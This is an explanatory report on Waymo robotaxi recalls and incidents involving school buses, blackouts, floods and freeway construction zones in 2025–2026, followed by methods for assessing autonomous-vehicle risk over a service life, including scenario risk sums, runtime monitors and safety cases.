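The Austin school district recorded 19 cases of Waymo robotaxis illegally passing school buses in the 2025–2026 school year. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts.

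An incident on 12 January 2026 involved a different kind of error, a wrong answer from a remote assistant. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo approached a school bus from the opposite direction in clear, dry weather and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

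The car had stopped correctly, but the human assistant gave it the wrong answer. The preliminary account does not include the reason for the error or what the assistant could see. The NTSB is still investigating the probable cause.

The design of the fallback also matters, because one wrong answer was enough to move the car. Suppose the software puts the probability that the bus's signals are active at 90%, and assistants answer 1% of such questions wrongly, independently of the software's own errors. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is still

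(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 8.3%

When children may be crossing, an 8% chance may justify waiting or asking a second person, even though the assistant is right 99% of the time.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

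"Most" is hard to interpret without the total number of incidents, because the period after the fix was much longer. If there were 10 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 20 in the next 35 weeks of school, two thirds would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by about half, from 1.1 to 0.6. But a remedy should end the faulty behaviour, so even a much lower rate would need an explanation. The fix may have been incomplete, or the later incidents may have had other causes, such as wrong answers from assistants. NHTSA's query is meant to determine why they happened.

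### A blackout and a queue for human help

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. With so many signals out, these requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited for a reply and added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

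The software already had a procedure for dark traffic lights, and Waymo says it had worked in smaller outages. The difference this time was the number of cars encountering dark lights at once.

A hypothetical example shows why this overwhelms a fallback that is adequate on normal days. Suppose 600 cars each send a request about every five hours, and an assistant takes one minute to handle each one. That makes 120 requests an hour, enough to keep two assistants busy on average. If the requests are independent, the number in progress at any moment follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2. More than eight are in progress only 0.02% of the time, so eight assistants seem to be enough.

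In a blackout, each car might send a request after every 25 minutes of driving. Answering them all promptly would take about 23 assistants. The eight on duty can answer eight requests a minute, so eight cars set off again each minute, and each drives for 25 minutes. At any time, about 200 cars (8 × 25) are moving and the other 400 are stopped in traffic, each waiting about 50 minutes for an answer.

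The mismatch is worse for a bigger fleet. Independent requests even out as their number grows, so on a normal day a fleet of 6,000 cars needs only about 37 assistants for the same level of service, less than five times as many as the smaller fleet. In the blackout it would need about 230, ten times as many as the smaller fleet. If both are staffed for a normal day, the smaller fleet has about a third of the assistants it needs in a blackout, and the larger one has about a sixth.

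Waymo says it set its confirmation rules out of caution during early deployment and is now adapting them to its current scale. It is also giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the example with 600 cars, reducing the requests to one per 100 minutes of driving would keep about six assistants busy, so eight could handle the work. But the cars would then cross more junctions without a human check. The safety of this change depends on how often the checks used to prevent a mistake. Waymo does not give that figure in its account, nor the number of requests or the length of the delays.

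### Floods and a smaller operating domain

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to drive through, but the car only slowed down and kept going. A runtime monitor that only recognised unfamiliar images would not have solved this, because the software had already detected the hazard, at least in part, and responded wrongly. Waymo has not publicly explained why its software slowed cars on faster roads instead of stopping them.

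That same day, Waymo narrowed the cars' operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them from driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. It later filed a recall for 3,791 vehicles and called the restrictions an interim remedy, with a final one still in development. NHTSA replied that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and required an amended report describing one.

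Narrowing the operating domain is quick because engineers don't have to find the fault, and it avoids the risk of a regression because the driving software stays the same. The drawbacks are lost service and dependence on the forecast. Suppose weather controls suspend 2% of service hours, and those hours would have contained 90% of the cars' encounters with floods. The company loses little business, but in the remaining 10% of encounters the cars will behave as they did before. Weather controls would also miss a flood caused by a burst water main on a dry day.

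### Freeway construction

According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company began offering public freeway rides in November 2025. The public service enlarged the operating domain, and with more driverless cars on freeways came more encounters with lane closures, which can put cones, temporary signs, and roadwork vehicles in normal traffic lanes.

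NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of incidents. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs announcing ramp closures and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to improve its awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could identify and address the root causes.

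In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. It said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If the software did not recognise the zone, the developers need better detection and perhaps more images of road works. If it recognised the zone but treated another hazard as more serious, better detection would not help. The fault may also have differed between cars.

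The June remedy addressed both by improving recognition of construction zones, giving them higher priority, and slowing a car that might already be in one. Waymo also changed how it tracks planned closures and made more remote assistance available. It began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway service on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June. NHTSA published an earlier version of the report, dated 17 June, that described these measures only in general terms. The amended version, dated 2 July, describes the remedy in much more detail but still has no entry under cause.

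The incidents resumed in the autumn, when eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more did so on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The last three incidents came three days after a software update meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). A day later, a Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder, apparently trying to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

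On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applies to both Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits. A DMV spokesperson told KQED, for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the "recurring incursions" had continued after earlier restrictions and corrective actions, and endangered construction workers. Waymo can return once it shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. It also stopped freeway service in its other markets, and plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

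Waymo filed two new recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes and has no final remedy yet, so Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. The other concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had completed the software update for this problem on 6 November. An officer's signal to stop still applies when a lorry hides the officer, so the right action then depends on what the camera recorded a few seconds earlier.

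The public accounts do not show whether the June remedy failed or the autumn closures differed from those in spring. Wilkins quotes an official description, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid", which again covers both detection and response. The accounts also give no freeway mileage, so it is impossible to tell whether the rate of incidents fell after June.

Counting cars may exaggerate how many different situations caused trouble. Five of the six Phoenix incidents occurred on one day, and all seven May incidents also occurred on a single day. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake, so a closure that the software misinterprets can affect every car that reaches it until someone intervenes. Human drivers vary more, and many would follow the cars ahead around the cones. Seven cars at one closure are therefore statistically closer to one observation than to seven,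 although each car is a separate danger to the workers behind the cones.

### Sorting out the causes

The table lists the documented contributors to each event. A dash means that the sources report none, which does not rule one out.

| Event | Changed environment | Changed software | Enlarged operating domain | Human error | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | – | August release altered predictions | – | – | whether the changed part is learned |
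| School bus, 12 January 2026 | – | – | – | assistant's wrong answer | what the assistant could see |
| Blackout, December 2025 | thousands of dark signals | – | – | – | number of requests and length of delays |
| Flood, April 2026 | flooded road | – | – | – | why the car did not stop |
| Freeways, April and May 2026 | lane and ramp closures | – | public freeway rides | – | detection or priorities |
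| Freeways, October and November 2026 | lane closures, police slowing traffic | updates in June and on 6 November | public freeway rides | – | whether the June remedy failed |

The school-bus regression is the most clearly documented. Waymo names the release, the part that changed and the older features that turned the new predictions into a wrong action. The table lists updates for the autumn freeway incidents only because they preceded the incidents. Those updates may have made the problem better or worse, or had no effect.

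Listing the freeway service as a contributor is also an inference. Expanding service to freeways made the incidents in freeway construction zones possible. But road works have always been part of freeway driving, and Waymo had tested its cars on freeways for years. The fault could be thin coverage of the new domain, a badly chosen priority, or something else.

The distinction affects what a company can do in the first hours. After a bad release, it can return to the previous version if that does not bring back older faults. It can also stop operating in part of its domain, as Waymo did with freeways. It cannot reverse a flood or a blackout, so it needs a safe fallback in advance. If an assistant gives a wrong answer, the company needs better information, training or a second check, and retraining the driving model might not help.

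### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has cited its overall safety record when announcing these recalls. In December 2025, it claimed "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). That is about 92% fewer. Rivers reports a later claim of 95% fewer serious crashes.

The comparison works by dividing crashes by distance:

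reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes / Waymo miles) / (human crashes / human miles)

Human crash rates are hard to compare with Waymo's because city streets have different crash rates from country roads, and people often don't report minor crashes, while Waymo has to report its crashes to NHTSA. Waymo researchers addressed this in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). They matched the human figures to the places, road types and vehicle types in Waymo's service, and compared more serious outcomes, such as crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo was not significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types they studied.

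That is strong evidence about ordinary city driving, and small errors in the human figures are unlikely to explain a difference of this size. But Waymo's own employees chose the comparison. The human benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. The data end in January 2025, before the public freeway service, the faulty August release and the blackout, so they are weaker evidence about later software on freeways.

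Deaths are too rare to support firm conclusions over this many miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the average for human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the same result, since 3 divided by 275 million is about 1.09 per 100 million.

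Another criticism would apply even if the data were perfect. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that being safer than human drivers on average is not enough for a vehicle to count as safe. A fleet could reduce total injuries and still shift risk onto a vulnerable group or repeatedly break a traffic law that protects that group.

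### A good average with recurring failures

A robotaxi fleet can have an excellent crash record and a persistent problem with school buses, because encounters with school buses are a tiny part of driving. Suppose human drivers cause 400 injury crashes per 100 million miles and the fleet causes 80. Suppose the fleet also illegally passes stopped school buses ten times as often as people do, and one illegal pass in 500 injures someone.

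| Per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Robotaxi fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes in other driving | 400 | 80 |
| Illegal school-bus passes | 20 | 200 |
| Injury crashes from those passes | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| All injury crashes | 400.04 | 80.4 |

With these invented numbers, the fleet's overall reduction is 79.9%, compared with 80.0% if it passed school buses no more often than people do. A tenfold increase in a danger to schoolchildren changes the overall figure by a tenth of a percentage point. The true ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate could be much lower than ten. Waymo's safety board reviewed data on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but its report does not include the figures. Human drivers also do this, including the five who passed the bus in Austin on 12 January.

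None of the school-bus passes in the December recall or the 11 closed-lane entries in the November recall ended in a collision, so they added nothing to the crash count, but they were not necessarily safe. Even if each of the 12 passes that led to citations had carried the same independent risk of a collision, 12 passes without one would be compatible with a risk of up to 22% per pass, at 95% confidence. Near misses and traffic violations therefore have to be counted separately from crashes.

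Crash statistics can also include crashes that don't show a recurring fault. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The crash counts against Waymo's average, but the count alone is not enough to judge whether the car should have driven more slowly with children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby.

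Waymo's record supports an argument against broad restrictions. If its cars are much safer than human drivers on city streets, banning them there would probably cause more crashes than it prevented, because many passengers would travel with human drivers instead. The 2025 study gives little support for applying this argument to freeways. California's ban covers only freeways, where the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones.

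## A risk assessment for the whole service life: the National Academies' scenario method

A fleet's average crash rate can stay low while one kind of failure keeps recurring, as in the school-bus example. A risk assessment for the whole service life therefore has to estimate the risk of each type of situation separately and revise the estimates as conditions change. In its 2025 report, the National Academies committee proposed a method for developing learned components that starts by dividing risk by type of situation.

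### Accuracy targets for each scenario

Engineers first divide the operating domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing or a merge onto a motorway. A scenario can also specify the weather and what is nearby, such as parked cars or cyclists. The committee wants the catalogue to be exhaustive, which is much harder for a car than for a warehouse robot.

The engineers then work out what could go wrong in each scenario. In Dietterich's lorry example, another vehicle cuts in from the left, and the lorry could hit something in front, behind or beside it, or leave the road. A minimum following distance reduces this risk, but only if perception, brakes and steering all work well enough to maintain it, so the scenario leads to specific requirements for each of them.

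For a learned component, the requirements include how much training data each scenario needs and how the data should vary. To estimate the amount, developers collect a first batch and plot a learning curve, which relates error to the amount of data. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 8% of pedestrians in rain after training on 10,000 rainy images and 4% after training on 40,000. If every fourfold increase halves the error, reaching 1% takes 640,000 images. If that costs too much, the designers can settle for 2% with 160,000 images and reduce the danger by other means, perhaps a second sensor or a lower speed in rain. The curve flattens once more data cannot fix most of the remaining errors, such as missing a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

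For training, the committee suggests cost-sensitive learning, which gives more weight to errors in scenarios where they do more harm, to avoid sacrificing rare cases such as fog. It calls the whole approach a fundamental change because developers no longer assume that training and test data come from a single fixed distribution.

### Calibration and a separate test team

Each component also has to give a calibrated estimate of its uncertainty. If a detector assigns a 90% probability to many detections, about 90% of them should be correct. The committee wants engineers to check this within each scenario, because an overall check can hide large errors. Suppose 5% of these detections occur in fog, and the detector is right 52% of the time in fog and 92% of the time otherwise. Overall it is right 90% of the time (0.05 × 52% + 0.95 × 92%), so an overall check would miss its overconfidence in fog.

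Calibrated uncertainty lets the rest of the system act cautiously. If the camera cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car can slow down and approach until the view improves. Calibration takes relatively little data, but the data must closely resemble the conditions the system will meet in use, so a change in the surroundings can make the calibration inaccurate. Some outputs are easy to recalibrate during operation. A car that predicts where a pedestrian will walk, for example, can compare the prediction with the pedestrian's actual path a few seconds later.

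A separate team verifies the system, using data it has specified and collected itself. If the developers forgot about snow when they gathered training data, they would probably forget it in their tests too. The committee also suggests that several teams write the requirements independently, and it treats agreement between them as an important sign that the requirements are valid. Agreement is weaker evidence if the teams have similar experience and overlook the same things.

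The verification team also tests two kinds of detector. A domain detector detects when the system has left its operating domain, and its training data must include as many ways of leaving as possible. A novelty detector flags unfamiliar inputs at runtime. To test it, engineers withhold some known kinds of unusual object from training and count how many it catches. They can repeat the test with more kinds in the training set and extrapolate the trend.

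As with the robot tests, this assumes that known novelties represent future ones. The committee found that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. For example, engineers might vary the height, width, colour and speed of vehicles in the training data, but the system could still miss a one-wheeled electric board if the board differs from known vehicles mainly in how its rider stands and leans. The committee therefore wants the cycle of finding new things and retraining, which it calls the outer loop, to continue after deployment.

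### Risk as a sum over scenarios

The committee defines risk as harm multiplied by probability. For a system in use at time t, one can write this as a sum over scenarios:

R(t) = Σ λₛ(t) × pₛ(t) × hₛ(t)

- **λₛ(t)** is how often scenario s occurs, for example per million trips.
- **pₛ(t)** is the probability that the system fails in one such encounter.
- **hₛ(t)** is the average harm per failure, for example in injuries.

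*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines the probability of failure similarly, weighting each detailed scenario by how often it occurs in operation.

All three terms can change after deployment, and different changes affect different terms:

| Change | Example | Effect on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | more fog | λ rises for fog scenarios |
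| Label shift | a new tram stop brings more pedestrians | λ rises for pedestrian scenarios, and p may change if the detector assumes the old share |
| Concept drift | the same traffic count now calls for different signal timing | p rises |
| Sensor ageing | a lens hazes over | p rises in every scenario that relies on the lens |
| Software update | a new release alters predictions | p rises or falls, perhaps in only a few scenarios |
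| Faster roads | a robotaxi service adds motorways | h rises, and new scenarios appear |
| Novel input | a new kind of vehicle | the sum gains a term that nobody has estimated |

The classification depends on how finely engineers divide the scenarios. If the catalogue has one entry for all right turns, more fog leaves its λ unchanged and raises its p. With separate entries for fog and clear weather, engineers can update the risk from a weather report without retesting the detector.

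### Uncertain frequencies and unlisted scenarios

Nobody knows the future frequencies exactly, so the National Academies committee proposes keeping the risk below the tolerated level for a whole range of them. Here is an invented example, in which a robotaxi makes one right turn across a crossing per trip and each failure causes 0.5 injuries on average:

| Weather | Failure probability per turn | Turns per million, expected mix | Injuries, expected mix | Turns per million, bad mix | Injuries, bad mix |
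|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1 in 1,000,000 | 895,000 | 0.45 | 770,000 | 0.39 |
| Rain | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.50 | 200,000 | 1.00 |
| Fog | 1 in 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.50 | 30,000 | 3.00 |
| Total | | 1,000,000 | 1.45 | 1,000,000 | 4.39 |

If the limit is 2 injuries per million trips, the system meets it under the expected mix of weather but exceeds it under the bad mix. Suspending service in fog would lower the risk under the bad mix to about 1.4 injuries per million trips.

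The sum also needs an allowance for scenarios not on the list. The committee leaves open how to estimate the number of object types missing from the training data. The Good–Turing estimate, a classical statistical method, gives a partial answer. Under this method, the probability that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If the records of a million trips contain 20 kinds of situation that occurred only once, about 20 of the next million trips should involve a new kind. If the system fails in 5% of these and each failure causes 0.5 injuries, the allowance is 20 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5 injuries per million trips. With service suspended in fog, the total for the bad mix is then 1.9, just under the limit.

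The 5% is a guess, since nobody has tested the system in unlisted situations. The estimate also assumes that the future resembles the recorded period and that someone recognised each new situation as new.

The committee also warns that planning for the worst mix can hurt performance, because a single model built to be safe under every distribution may be too conservative to perform well. It suggests looking for methods that combine this robustness with adaptation during operation, for example by switching between models.

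### Estimating frequency and accuracy during operation

In use, engineers can often count a monitor's alarms but rarely know which of the system's outputs were wrong. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, developed a way to estimate accuracy from the alarms alone. They combine two known accuracies:

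accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy on familiar images + q × accuracy on shifted images

Here q is the share of recent images that differ from the training data. Developers measure both accuracies beforehand on labelled images and estimate q during operation from the alarm rate. Because the monitor makes mistakes, they correct for its false alarms and missed detections:

q = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

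Suppose a monitor flags 90% of shifted images, wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and has recently flagged 13.5% of all images. Then the share of shifted images is q = (13.5 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 10%. If the detector is right on 98% of familiar images and 70% of shifted ones, its current accuracy is about 95.2%.

The researchers tested the method on five image datasets by mixing in shifted images at different rates. The table shows how much accuracy the networks lost on shifted images. Its last column gives the average of the detection rate and the rate of correctly raising no alarm for the best monitor they tried on each dataset.

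| Dataset | Source of the shift | Accuracy, familiar images | Accuracy, shifted images | Best monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCT | different wildlife cameras | 91% | 31% | 89% |
| NICO++ | different backgrounds and seasons | 94% | 24–27% | 90% |
| Office-31 | different types of camera | 39% | 5% | 89% |
| Office-Home | art, clip art and product pictures | 40% | 11–30% | 61% |
| Polyps | different hospitals and equipment | 87% | 33–74% | 75% |

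The method's accuracy estimates were typically off by 1 to 10 percentage points. When shifted images were rare, the usual practice of quoting the accuracy on ordinary validation images did about as well. When they were common, the method's error was often at least ten times smaller. Its estimates were worse where different kinds of shift had very different effects, because it assumes one accuracy for all shifted images. In Office-Home, for example, the network did much better on product pictures than on art.

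The method also relies on the monitor catching new kinds of shift as often as old ones. If the monitor in the worked example caught only 45% of a new kind of shift, a true q of 10% would produce alarms on 9% of images. The formula would then estimate q at 4.7%, making the estimated risk too low.

For polyp detection, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues attached a cost to each outcome, which plays the role of h. A correct detection cost $635 and a missed polyp $6,735, figures they chose mainly for illustration. If a doctor checked every image, the average cost would be about $1,925. Without a monitor, the network cost more than that once about 40% of images were shifted. With a monitor that called a doctor after each alarm, it stayed cheaper until about 90% of images were shifted. Improving the monitor also saved more than improving the network by the same amount.

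An error of one percentage point is small enough for decisions like these but far too large for a car, where the difference between an acceptable and an unacceptable system may be one failure per 100,000 trips. For such rare failures, engineers can use the method to detect that conditions have changed, but they need other evidence to calculate the risk.

### Detection and repair time

The harm from a new hazard depends heavily on how long people take to notice and fix it. Suppose a hazard appears that causes one failure per 100,000 trips in a fleet making 50,000 trips a day. That is 0.5 failures a day. If the company takes 10 days to detect the problem and another 20 to repair it, the expected number of failures is

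0.5 × (10 + 20) = 15

If the company keeps its vehicles away from the hazard as soon as it detects the problem, only the first 10 days count, and the expected number falls to 5. If a restriction removes 90% of the remaining exposure, the expected number is 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 6. Restricting operation achieves most of what an instant repair would, so it is valuable to plan the restrictions in advance.

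Fleet size changes which delay matters more. Suppose the company needs five failures before it recognises a pattern. A fleet ten times as large reaches five failures in one day rather than ten days, so the company detects the problem sooner, though after the same number of failures. But during a 20-day repair without restrictions, the larger fleet would have another 100 failures and the smaller one 10. As a fleet grows, its owner needs to repair or restrict it faster to keep the total harm from each new hazard the same.

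Companies can also detect a problem before anyone is hurt. Dietterich recommends counting anomalies and near misses as early evidence of new kinds of failure. If the hazard causes 20 near misses for every failure, the fleet has 10 near misses a day. An attentive team might then restrict operation after one day, during which the expected number of failures is 0.5.

Some near misses are hard to recognise. In one of Dietterich's examples, a car must stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian jumps out of its way. The car's records show that it kept its distance, so nothing seems wrong. To count this as a near miss, software has to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had kept walking.

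A company also needs to decide in advance how many near misses should trigger an investigation. If near misses occur independently and normally average two a week, a threshold of seven in one week would trigger a needless investigation about once every four years. If a new hazard raised the average to six a week, the company would reach the threshold after about two and a half weeks on average. A lower threshold would detect the change sooner but cause more needless investigations.

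### What the assessment has to cover

The formula and the earlier cases lead to a list of subjects for a lifetime assessment:

| Subject | What the assessment should state |
|---|---|
| Sensor ageing | how fast each sensor drifts, and how accurate the system is just before each recalibration |
| Changed surroundings | a range for each scenario's frequency, and how often someone updates it |
| Wider area of use | the scenarios that the new area adds, and their test results before the expansion |
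| Software updates | results for each scenario and for the whole system, and a version to return to |
| Monitors and fallbacks | missed and false alarms, warning time, and the harm that the fallback itself can cause |
| Shared shocks | how many units an event could affect at once, and the capacity of the fallback at that moment |
| Human helpers | error rate, response time, and workload on the worst day |
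| Detection and repair | the expected time for each, and how much exposure a restriction removes |
| Triggers for reassessment | thresholds set in advance, and who has authority to stop operation |
| Retirement | when support ends, and what happens to units still in use |

Shared shocks need a separate calculation, because the formula gives only an average. Suppose one hazard disables a single robotaxi each month and another disables 12 on one icy night a year. Both contribute 12 failures a year to the sum. A company that can recover two stranded cars at a time can handle the monthly failures, but on the icy night ten cars would be left in traffic, where each could cause further accidents.

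The people who run a system can change as much as its surroundings do. Dietterich treats a system's operators, maintainers and regulators as part of what keeps it safe, and he lists budget cuts and staff reductions among the disturbances they must withstand. If a company halves its team of remote assistants, p or h may rise in every scenario where a car relies on them, even though the software and the streets stay the same.

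A problem that returns after a fix, as happened with Waymo's cars in closed motorway lanes, should trigger a reassessment. A recurrence suggests that the company's estimate of p after the repair was too low or that the situations have changed, and either would affect the whole calculation.

The formula has no repair time to use once a manufacturer ends support, because no one is repairing the hazards. The hazard in the fleet example would cause about 180 failures a year for as long as the vehicles kept running. An assessment should therefore set a date or condition for switching off the learned functions, or name someone who will take over monitoring and repairs.

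### How much failure-free driving is enough?

Some of the evidence for a low p has to come from operation. Before deployment, there is rarely enough of it. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated the distance n that vehicles must drive without a failure to show, with confidence C, that the failure rate per mile is at most F:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

At 95% confidence and the human death rate, this gives the 275 million miles mentioned earlier. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph (40 km/h) would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

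Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. The safer the vehicles are, the longer the measurement takes. Injuries are more common, so they are easier to study. Human driving results in 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet does no worse.

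At the two million miles a week that Waymo was driving in October 2025, a large fleet could cover 275 million miles in a little over two and a half years. But the formula assumes a constant failure rate, and the software, the service area and the traffic would all change several times in that period, so the miles would not all be evidence about the same system.

*Driving to Safety* uses only the test miles. A Bayesian calculation can also include other knowledge, such as simulation results, by starting from a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible failure rates. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that the answer depends heavily on the prior when the data contain no failures. In its conservative method, assessors state only a few beliefs that they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

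Suppose assessors are 90% sure that a vehicle's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. In the least favourable case, the other 10% of the probability lies just above the human rate, where failures are still rare enough to go unseen for a long time. Even then, 76 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessors are initially only 50% sure, they need about 300 million miles. The reduction in mileage comes entirely from the stronger initial belief, which the assessors have to justify with evidence other than the driving record.

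### Evidence from before a change

After a change, companies tend either to keep all their old evidence or to discard it. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) propose a middle way. In their example, a car has driven safely in a city in autumn and winter, and assessors want to know how far this record applies to the same car in spring and summer. According to weather and traffic data, 14% of winter scenarios are adverse, compared with 9% in summer. On this basis, the assessors are 90% sure that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter.

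The claim was that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter data, the conservative confidence in this claim was 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raised it to 89.9%. About 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would have had the same effect. More winter data would add very little, because confidence would then be limited by the assessors' doubt about whether the car fails no more often in summer than in winter.

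The exchange rate applies only to this example, and it depends on moving to easier conditions. A company that expands from a dry city to a foggy one has no comparable reason to think that conditions in the new city are at least as easy.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car's software fixed and leave updates to future work. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that, for learned components, data from earlier software versions probably cannot support a claim about reliability, because nobody can explain the models well enough to know what has stayed the same. The earlier experiment with image classifiers that differed only in their random seed supports this view.

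Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, are more hopeful about systems whose parts have clearly defined interfaces. If an updated component still meets its contract of assumptions and guarantees, engineers may need to re-examine only that component. If the update changes what the component's output means, several claims about other parts may no longer hold. They note that researchers still have to develop principled rules for deciding how much to re-examine. Even if engineers can limit their review to an updated pedestrian detector, they still have to show that the new version meets the old contract, which is most of the work.

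Releasing an update in stages can limit the harm while a company collects new evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which each stage of deployment depends on a conservative prediction of failure-free operation over a limited period ahead. Suppose the fleet that makes 50,000 trips a day first installs an update on 1% of its vehicles. A fault that causes one failure per 1,000 trips would then cause one every two days, instead of the 50 a day it would cause after a full release. But a fault that causes one failure per 100,000 trips would take 200 days on average to appear, and the company would probably have released the update to everyone by then.

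### Can the list of scenarios ever be complete?

Zhao and colleagues raise several objections to relying on lists of scenarios. Speed, distance, weather and the behaviour of other road users combine in far too many ways to test them all, and there is no agreed point at which to stop. Engineers have to divide continuous quantities such as speed into ranges, and the choice of ranges is partly arbitrary. Even if tests cover every item on the list, the remaining risk is unknown, because knowing which situations were tested is little help in estimating how often the system will fail.

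Finding more faults does not necessarily make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM programs in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. A team that searches for difficult scenarios could fix hundreds of such faults and still reduce the risk less than by fixing one that causes frequent failures, the kind that ordinary driving tends to reveal first.

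The formula addresses part of this objection by weighting each scenario by its frequency and including an allowance for unlisted ones, though that allowance remains the least reliable number in the sum. Zhao and colleagues themselves accept that scenario tests can support an estimate of risk if engineers also use data on how often the scenarios occur.

The other reply is to treat the list as provisional and keep the whole safety argument up to date. Engineers often present this argument as a safety case, a document that connects each safety claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, is built around such cases. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) notes growing awareness that a fixed safety case can become obsolete as operating conditions change.

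UL 4600 links claims to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim no longer holds. Lagging indicators, such as the number of accidents, measure harm that has already happened. Leading indicators, such as the number of low-confidence classifications, can give a warning before harm happens.

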